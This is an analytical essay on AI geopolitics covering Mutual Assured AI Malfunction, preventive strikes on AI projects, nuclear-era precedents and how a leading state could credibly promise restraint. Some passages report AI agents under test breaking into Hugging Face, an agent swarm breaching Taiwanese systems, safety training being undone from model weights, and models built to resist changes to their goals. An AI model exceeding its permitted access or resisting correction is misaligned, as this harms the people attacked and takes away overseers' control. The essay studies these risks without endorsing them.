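*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening military strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that could neither steal the model nor quietly disrupt the project would have to accept the leader's advantage or use force. Delaney therefore lists not pursuing the very highest level of cybersecurity as an option for people who want rivals to keep one another in check. But weaker defences may also let in criminals.

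### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could prevent a bid for AI monopoly. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

They claim that MAIM already describes the world, for these reasons:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
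2. Rivals would therefore treat its project as a threat to their survival, whatever it promised.
3. They could disrupt the project, because advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with poor security.
4. A state that expects this has much less reason to make the attempt.

They also argue governments should strengthen MAIM, because the same fears could otherwise lead to hasty and mistaken attacks. They want rivals to watch each other's projects, discuss which ones they would sabotage, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later warned against protecting projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection itself as a drastic escalation.

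Under the proposed responses, rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The leader could stop at any point before the responses escalate further.

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which a state that attacks can expect its victim to destroy it in return. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, rivals mainly threaten to make the leader's project fail before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could verify a more stable arrangement.

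Attacks on Iran's nuclear program support the idea that states sometimes attack dangerous projects. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and attacking the United States or China, which do, would be far more dangerous.

There is little public evidence that MAIM already operates. David Abecassis asks in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) why we don't already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seemed to expect a sudden, decisive shift. Supporters of MAIM can answer that nobody has yet made the kind of bid that would provoke sabotage, but if so, the theory remains untested.

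### Can rivals see the danger coming?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may fail to notice a dangerous project or may attack a harmless one. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that needed much less computing power than American ones. Spies may also struggle to follow progress that comes in fast bursts or work that is spread across many laboratories.

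Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and American officials wrongly concluding that it is about to build superintelligence. Even fairly good intelligence could produce many such mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has started a dangerous project, and that American analysts would detect a real project 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the project is real is only about 32%.

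Spying may also look like theft to the leader, because an agent with enough access to judge a model's progress might be able to copy its weights.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are located. They are right that false alarms would happen without MAIM, but a government that has already prepared attacks and promised to use them could do more harm in response to one.

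Abecassis sees this argument as circular because rivals are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments have little reason to accept inspections unless pressured. Vague threats might start a move toward inspections, but a leader could also respond by hiding more.

### Where is the red line?

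A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence may consist of many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because the leader could keep advancing without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. If AI systems did 60% of a company's research one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after, a rival could reasonably object at any of these points or at none.

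Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They say that in most projections this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows precisely how destructive such an attack would have to be.

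The power grid is an easier case, however, because everyone notices when a city loses electricity. People outside a company might not notice when its last human researchers stop making the important decisions. Hendrycks and Khoja's example shows that a threat can be vague about how much harm is too much, but not that it works when outsiders can't tell whether the forbidden thing has happened.

Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, for instance at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a limit would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI, so governments might be less willing to accept it.

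### What if sabotage only causes a delay?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project, since companies can rebuild data centres and move their work elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers who notice damage to a model can return to an earlier version. He also notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this slowed AI development without stopping it. A few games are weak evidence about what governments would do, but they show that sabotage and racing can happen at the same time.

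The leader may risk sabotage if the prize is large enough. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, and the project costs 10. The leader should then try unless sabotage has at least a 90% chance of success. If it can recover 8 of the 10 by selling ordinary AI services, that threshold rises to 98%. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a similar objection by Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, Mueller and Mazarr, that a leader that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it.

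Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined leader. The leader would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might choose slower methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. If it pressed on anyway, rivals would learn more about its intentions.

A delay could also be enough to prevent a monopoly, because rivals mainly fear the gap between themselves and the leader. But if the leader is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back by eight, the attacker ends up two months ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to sabotage the attacker. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked its AI projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks a Chinese government worried enough to use sabotage would probably agree to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

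Abecassis worries that if delay is not enough, rivals might threaten the leader's interests outside AI, so that a bid for monopoly would leave the leader worse off even if it succeeded. That would be a stronger deterrent, but it would turn MAIM into a threat of punishment and make a wider war more likely.

### Could the threats cause a war?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's AI projects suspiciously, knowing that missing a warning might be fatal. The country in the lead would have reason to hurry if it feared sabotage, because once it had superintelligence it could prevent further attacks. The three also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

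Even a cyberattack might lead to a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. MAIM would then fail because nobody would believe the threat of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that threatens to sabotage its project is defending itself. They think a series of escalating responses agreed in advance would be safer than leaving each government to improvise. They also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models.

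Much depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small and uneven steps, with no moment when one country could impose its will on the others. If he is right, MAIM would encourage governments to prepare for attacks they have little reason to make. But if a leap seemed close, governments would probably consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and agreed limits might then prevent some mistakes.

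The disagreement affects how well a country should protect its AI. MAIM requires projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr would instead disperse, conceal and defend data centres so that an attacker could not expect to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Resilience would make sabotage less tempting while the two sides are fairly equal, but during a bid for monopoly it would also protect the project that rivals most want to stop.

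### One estimate of the chances

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the argument. He assumes that the United States is ahead and gives each premise a probability on the condition that the earlier ones hold:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with sabotage or attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
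3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would give about 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

The same figures also give a probability for each way in which MAIM could fail:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
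| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

By Delaney's estimates, there is a 42% chance that China would seriously disrupt American AI, and in about two-fifths of those cases the United States would keep developing it. MAIM would then have led to attacks between nuclear powers without ending the race.

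### When nobody knows who attacked

The victim of sabotage also has to work out who is responsible. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make this harder, because an AI system could imitate another country's code and methods. They also raise the possibility of an attack by an "autonomous swarm with no clear operator," which would leave the victim unsure whom to punish.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which up to eight AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, spent four days breaking into Taiwanese government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was behind it. Dream, an Israeli security firm that studied the attack, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. Lee discusses the attack as part of China's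 cyber campaign against Taiwan, and argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the models' developers don't report criminal misuse.

The other incident was an accident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Unlike the swarm that Wildeford and Delaney imagined, these agents had an operator that could identify them.

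Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a leader that expects sabotage may hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. That is plausible for the general threat of sabotage. But they also want early acts of sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning because the leader might blame the wrong country, or think the damage was an accident and carry on.

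## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

An open attack, such as an air strike, is the most dangerous response to a bid for AI monopoly because the victim usually knows within hours who was behind it, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may never find out. No state is known to have bombed another country's AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence, but several governments have attacked nuclear programmes for similar reasons. Their record gives some idea of when states carry out such attacks.

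### When states have attacked nuclear programmes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policies differed widely, and when the state developing the technology was highly autocratic. By these measures, the United States looks more likely to attack a Chinese project than the reverse, because only China is an autocracy. But the pattern comes from a small number of cases, none involving AI.

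Most actual attacks on nuclear programs took place during existing wars. Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers hit the plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German nuclear research. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft attacked Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The best-known exception is Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Of the countries whose programmes were attacked in these cases, only Israel had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles towards its Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. The historical record therefore provides little evidence about an attack on an American or Chinese AI project, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

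### Attacks that governments decided against

In the early years of the Cold War, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. In a public speech in August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested starting a war to compel peace. Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech and suspended Anderson.

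That April, officials had already rejected a surprise attack in NSC 68, a secret review of American policy. They thought many Americans would find it repugnant. They also doubted it would force the Soviet Union to surrender, because the Red Army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. President Dwight Eisenhower privately raised the question again in 1953, but by early 1955 his government had formally ruled out preventive war.

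William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe a second debate, about China, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President John Kennedy, and in 1963 he had Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about stopping it, but Khrushchev was not interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power and that an attack would probably only delay it. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

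American intelligence on China's nuclear program was also less reliable than it seemed. In August 1964, analysts judged that China was unlikely to test a bomb that year, but it tested one in October. They had also expected the bomb to use plutonium. It used uranium, so a raid on the reactor that worried them might have missed the source of the fuel.

The Soviet Union also considered attacking China. In 1969, after fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. By then China had a few nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it began talks with China that October. The threat may have achieved more than bombing would have. This is probably the closest precedent for a strike on a leading AI project, because one nuclear power was considering bombing another.

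### How much delay does an attack buy?

Supporters of preventive attacks often cite Israel's 1981 air raid, which destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it started operating. The raid may have delayed one route to a nuclear bomb while pushing Iraq harder along another. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and that the raid turned a hesitant programme into a determined and secret one. Iraq never got a bomb, but it was working on enriching uranium when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

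Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor in Syria. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States bombed three of the sites. American estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years, and international inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in open conflict again.

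A country whose AI data centres had been hit would resemble Iran more than Syria. Most of its researchers would probably survive, and it could keep copies of the model weights in many places, which is much easier than hiding uranium. But it would still need chips, and China might take years to replace a large stock of them while American chip controls lasted. So the same damage would probably delay a Chinese project longer than an American one.

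### What would make an attack on an AI project likely?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for judging when AGI might lead to preventive war. A later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the same approach. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables in his newsletter, Import AI.

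One factor is the expected shift in the balance of power. The danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to stay ahead, since sudden and lasting shifts are the most dangerous kind in Powell's theory.

Another is how well a preventive strategy would work. An attacker would have to destroy only some of the targets, which makes this easier than disarming a nuclear power. Suppose an AI project needs the computing power of four data centres, and each missile strike has an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the country has ten such centres, the attacker has to destroy at least seven, and has about an 88% chance of doing so. If it has twenty, the attacker has to destroy at least seventeen, and the chance falls to about 41%. The calculation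 assumes that the attacker knows where all the centres are and that the strikes succeed or fail independently. It leaves out how the country would respond, which could include rebuilding underground.

The attacker also has to consider the consequences, which depend a good deal on how and where it attacks. Sabotage might lead to little more than a diplomatic protest, while missile strikes on American or Chinese soil could start a nuclear war. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, most American and Chinese data centres will be within their own countries, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Data centres that American companies build abroad have less of this protection.

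The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A government that expects a war anyway, or expects its rival to make excessive demands after growing stronger, gives up less by fighting early. Talk of second place as defeat does harm partly by encouraging these expectations. A Chinese official who believes that the United States will use AGI to dictate terms has less reason to value the present peace.

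Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework suggests why, since a government would have to be alarmed by the expected shift in power and also believe that force would prevent it with tolerable consequences. Many governments might meet the first condition but not the second. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

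### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Preventing the other side from getting AGI is worth 10 to each state if AGI proves decisive, and nothing if it doesn't. The leader already has AGI and knows what it can do, while the laggard has never seen it and is unsure. The leader's AGI also makes its attacks more effective.

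| | Laggard trying to prevent a monopoly | Leader trying to keep one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it gives to AGI being decisive | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that an attack works | 20% | 60% |
| Gain if AGI is decisive and the attack works | 10 | 10 |
| Expected gain from attacking | 1 | 6 |

The leader would attack even if it expected losses up to six times as large as the laggard would accept. It might also expect to lose less, if its AGI could defend it against retaliation. But a leader that is already safe and growing rich may see no need to attack, at least until its rival is close to catching up.

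The nuclear record fits this conclusion fairly well. The American proposals of 1950 and 1963 came from a country that was ahead and wanted to stay ahead. Israel, which has had undeclared nuclear weapons for decades, attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran to keep them from getting their own. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end the American monopoly between 1945 and 1949, though it also had no good way to do so.

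A state with an AI monopoly may have to attack other countries' projects to keep it. This is a problem for the Leviathan argument, which treats the arrival of a single overwhelming power as the end of the danger. The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb partly because it was unwilling to launch such attacks.

### Reasons to think the danger is greater

Writers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Burdette and Demelash consider it less likely than most, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, consider it more likely than most. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* also treats the danger as serious. Mazarr rejects MAIM but accepts that great powers have sometimes "lashed out in preventive wars" when they feared subjugation.

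Rendall and colleagues describe ways a war could start without either government calmly deciding that it was worth fighting. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and both may think they would win. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already broken into its systems. These arguments are more about miscalculation than planned preventive war, so a reader could accept them and still think a planned preventive war unlikely.

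Recent wars also show that nuclear weapons do not deter every attack on the countries that have them. In May 2025 India struck air bases in Pakistan. The next month Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers, some of them part of Russia's nuclear forces, at airfields thousands of kilometres from the front. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. A Chinese or American planner could conclude that a limited strike on a data centre would not lead to nuclear retaliation either.

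That would be a risky inference. Ukraine and Russia had been at war for more than three years, and India and Pakistan had long experience of limited fighting. The United States and China have not fought directly since the Korean War, which ended before China had nuclear weapons, and neither knows how the other would react to missiles on its territory. I find the low estimate convincing for an open attack planned in peacetime, but less so for sabotage, or for a strike during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, when a government might already expect war.

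### The Stokes report

In late August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The report is mainly about how AGI might increase or reduce American or Chinese power. The press focused on what Stokes thought the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first.

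*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes discussed the options open to a "laggard state". It could sabotage the leader's systems by sending people in or launching a cyberattack, which he thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last option he discussed was an attack with missiles and bombs. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling this option "the most dangerous" and saying that it carried the greatest risk of escalation.

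Stokes wanted the US government to study whether diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop a Chinese AGI, and to work out what intelligence it would need to justify such actions. He did not recommend bombing China now. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He also suggested stealing the technology, though he noted that US intelligence agencies had not organised themselves for that kind of spying in decades. The United States is a few months ahead in AI by most estimates, so the scenario depends on a surprise Chinese breakthrough.

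A US attack on a Chinese AGI project would be hard to time. Before China had AGI, the United States could not be sure that the project would succeed, and it might attack one that would have failed anyway. Once China had AGI, bombing data centres would only reduce the number of copies it could run, and retaliation would be more dangerous if the AGI had already helped with cyberattacks or weapons. The best time to attack would therefore be just before the project succeeded, when the evidence would still be incomplete.

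William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". TechRadar objected that the same reasoning would justify China in bombing American data centres. This is the security dilemma again, but it doesn't show that planning is wrong. A government may study an attack and conclude that it should never carry it out, as American officials did in 1964. However, a rival sees that the government is studying an attack without seeing that it has decided against one.

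China's state-run Global Times responded within days with *Military strikes on China's data centers*, which called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that China would not let the plan succeed. The commentary emphasized CNAS's links to the government. CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated White House policy on the region, and the commentary suggested that extreme ideas could become official policy in the same way. It also described the report as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from rules to "fantasies of force".

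The newspaper is known for being combative and had an obvious interest in making Washington look aggressive, and a commentary is not a Chinese government statement. Still, the newspaper treated one analyst's contingency plan as evidence of American intentions, much as Chinese military researchers had treated DeepMind's work on Go. It also called international cooperation on AI urgent, which a government preparing its own strikes would probably not emphasise.

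### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran reportedly struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. TechRadar claimed in passing that the attacks had knocked some American military systems offline, but that claim needs firmer evidence.

The attacks suggest that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets and can reach them. It has good military reasons to attack them that have nothing to do with AGI. David Deptula, a retired American air force general quoted by Fortune (2026), calls data a "strategic asset" and argues that the Pentagon needs data infrastructure to connect its aircraft, missiles, drones and satellites. An enemy that agreed with him would want to destroy the data centres.

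But the case provides almost no evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop an AI project. Iran was already fighting the United States, so it did not have to choose between attacking and staying at peace. There is no sign that it was trying to delay AGI, and the most important American training sites are not in the Gulf. The host countries also had no nuclear weapons.

The attacks matter more for where companies build. The Modern War Institute reports that security concerns have not fully deterred investors, and that Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to multi-gigawatt data centres. If American companies moved more of their most advanced work to the region, a rival could damage it without hitting the United States itself, which would lower the cost of an attack in RAND's framework. The institute also warns that if a large share of a country's economy depended on a few dozen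 enormous sites, planners would have to protect them even at home. Spreading the work over more sites would help, as in the example with ten and twenty data centres.

### Are well-informed leaders more dangerous?

An attack on an AI project makes sense only to leaders who expect the project to produce something extraordinary. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes three views of AI. The "mirage" view is that people are exaggerating what AI can do. The "normal technology" view is that AI resembles steam power or electricity, which changed the world gradually. The "autonomous power" view is that today's systems may lead to ones far more powerful than people, perhaps beyond anyone's control. Leaders who held either of the first two views would have no reason to risk a nuclear war by attacking a data centre.

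*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants disagreed about how much time there was to act, partly because they had different ideas of what AGI was. Those who thought it would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This suggests that people who expect such an advantage would also be in the greatest hurry to act, although an aggressive response need not be military, and participants in an exercise do not face the consequences of their decisions.

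Import AI concludes from RAND's work that if belief in powerful AI makes preventive attacks more likely, experts who explain the technology to politicians may be increasing the risk of war. The alternative is to say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. The newsletter treats this as a real dilemma, which is notable because Clark's company has an interest in governments taking powerful AI seriously.

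The size of this effect depends on how strongly a leader's beliefs are correlated. Suppose a leader would attack only if he believed that AGI was close, that it would be decisive, that the first country to get it would stay ahead, and that an attack would stop the rival without unacceptable consequences. If each belief has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that he holds all four is about 6%. But anyone who comes to expect an intelligence explosion will probably accept the first three together. If those three are always held together or not at all, the chance rises to 25%. One persuasive briefing, or a dramatic demonstration by a rival, could therefore raise the risk of an attack much faster than steady growth in knowledge would suggest.

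Keeping leaders ignorant is still a poor solution. Advisers who convince a president that superintelligence is possible can explain in the same briefing that its makers might lose control of it, which is a reason for both sides to slow down. They can also explain why a disarming strike would probably fail and why bombing data centres might gain only a few months. A leader who understands all this is less dangerous than one who knows only that the technology is decisive.

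Governments are also unlikely to stay ignorant if AI becomes as powerful as some expect. A government that notices late has less time to check what it hears or to bargain with the leading country. It would be safer for Chinese and American leaders to take the possibility of such powerful AI seriously while both still think it is years away, because neither would yet have to decide whether to attack.

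## Can a state that leads in AI reassure its rivals?

A state that leads in AI might make an attack on its project less likely by promising to behave well, because a rival would attack out of fear of what the leader would do with the result. But the leader may soon be strong enough to break its promise safely, so rivals have reason to doubt it. The same commitment problem undermined Reagan's offer to share missile defence.

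In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a believable promise of restraint, meaning that it would not threaten the survival of other countries even if AI made that easy. They call such abuse "trampling". The promise is narrow. The United States could still use AI to get better trade terms or more influence in Asia, so China might believe the promise and still dislike the peace that followed.

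### Why good conduct today proves little

A government's present behaviour is much better evidence of how it acts while other states can punish it than of how it would act with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A fixed penalty also matters less to a state as its power grows. Forfeiting $300 billion would cost a $30 trillion economy 1% of a year's output, but only 0.1% if AI made that economy ten times larger.

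They also describe a type-shift problem. In game theory, a player's "type" is a hidden characteristic, in this case how much the United States would want to dominate its rivals. That can change when a president leaves office, and even the same people may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach, but the standard models assume that a player's type is fixed.

Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 20 in a preventive war. In Patell and Guest's model, China attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20% (20 divided by 100). If each presidential election had a 15% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the risk over two elections would be about 28%. China might then trust a promise that had to survive one election but not two.

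The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

A costly signal is an expensive action that makes a state's statement more believable. An insincere state may be unwilling to take the action, or the action may reduce what the state would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's four categories of costly signals, which differ in when the state bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

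| | The state pays now | The state pays later |
|---|---|---|
| **Its conduct makes no difference** | Sunk costs | Instalment costs |
| **Its conduct affects the cost** | Reducible costs | Tying hands |

Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating China, a restrained one would gain nothing from doing so, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war.

A president could commit himself by publicly promising to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, since breaking the promise would damage his country's reputation. But the damage would have to be at least 50 to stop an aggressive government from breaking it, and it would probably be much smaller. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary to their benefit, and other countries can do little to a state that no longer needs them.

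Congress could raise the penalty by requiring the president to consult it before any first strike, but a narrowly worded requirement could miss some attacks. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an automated attack lasting an afternoon. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons are coming.

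One sunk cost would be a large payment now for research on making AI systems obey a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The specification would include respect for sovereignty. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would also gain the chance to dominate China later. China therefore couldn't tell from the payment which kind of government it faced. It might also conclude that the United States would have funded the research anyway, since developers want their models to follow instructions.

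If the United States committed to funding the same research every year, the later payments would be instalment costs. These have the same weakness, because the United States would owe them whether or not it kept its promise. Once dominant, it could also stop paying.

Reducible costs look more promising. The United States would pay them in advance and recover them by keeping its word. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which a third party holds property until the owner meets certain conditions. The United States could house many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it then attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

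The chips would still have to be worth at least 50 to an aggressive government, and a stockpile that seems enormous today might be trivial after a burst of AI-driven growth. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. American policy is moving away from placing chips abroad. On 20 November 2026, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

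A large enough penalty for breaking a promise can reassure China even if China never learns whether it is dealing with a restrained or an aggressive government. In Patell and Guest's model, both kinds of government make the promise, and the penalty stops the aggressive one from breaking it. This works for tying hands and for reducible costs, but not for costs that the state pays whatever it does.

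### Removing the option to dominate

A foreclosure guarantee would make it impossible for the leading state to trample its rivals, rather than just penalize it for doing so. For example, the United States could ensure that all its advanced AI systems refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, even if the president ordered them to.

Nobody knows how a state that leads in AI could reliably reassure its rivals. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse such requests. A rival such as China would need to know that a model had not changed since the last inspection and that no hidden model existed, which would require the kind of intrusive inspection that states usually reject. Even a system that refused all military work could make a scientific discovery that the armed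 forces then turned into a weapon.

The guarantee would also have to hold when AI systems help build their successors. Developers could try to make each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. But this would deliberately make it harder for people to change an AI system's goals, which they need to be able to do if those goals turn out to be dangerous. It could increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is one of the dangers an AI Leviathan is supposed to remove.

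Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The United States would have to convert most of its arsenal, because China would still worry about any unconverted weapons. Each side would also have reason to fool the sensors that detect attacks. The owner could fake an attack to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace, which would only require tracking the missile's location.

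Another mechanism would cut the power to military data centres if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a member reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic switch is dangerous if an enemy can trigger it with false evidence. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they are not sure that it should.

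### How much does a rival have to believe?

Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and want to use it against them, making restraint credible would take a great deal of policy work and several technical breakthroughs. They expect the task to be easier in practice because rivals are unsure.

Suppose China thinks there is a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then trample China. The combined risk is about 25%, above the 20% at which China attacks in the earlier example. If American measures lowered the chance of being trampled to 45%, the combined risk would fall to about 19% and China would wait. But if China were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the same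 measures would leave the risk at 45%. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but promises that were good enough a year earlier might fail after an intelligence explosion in an American laboratory. The explosion would quickly remove much of China's doubt about the first two points, and there would be little time to add stronger promises.

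### What other proposals ask a rival to believe

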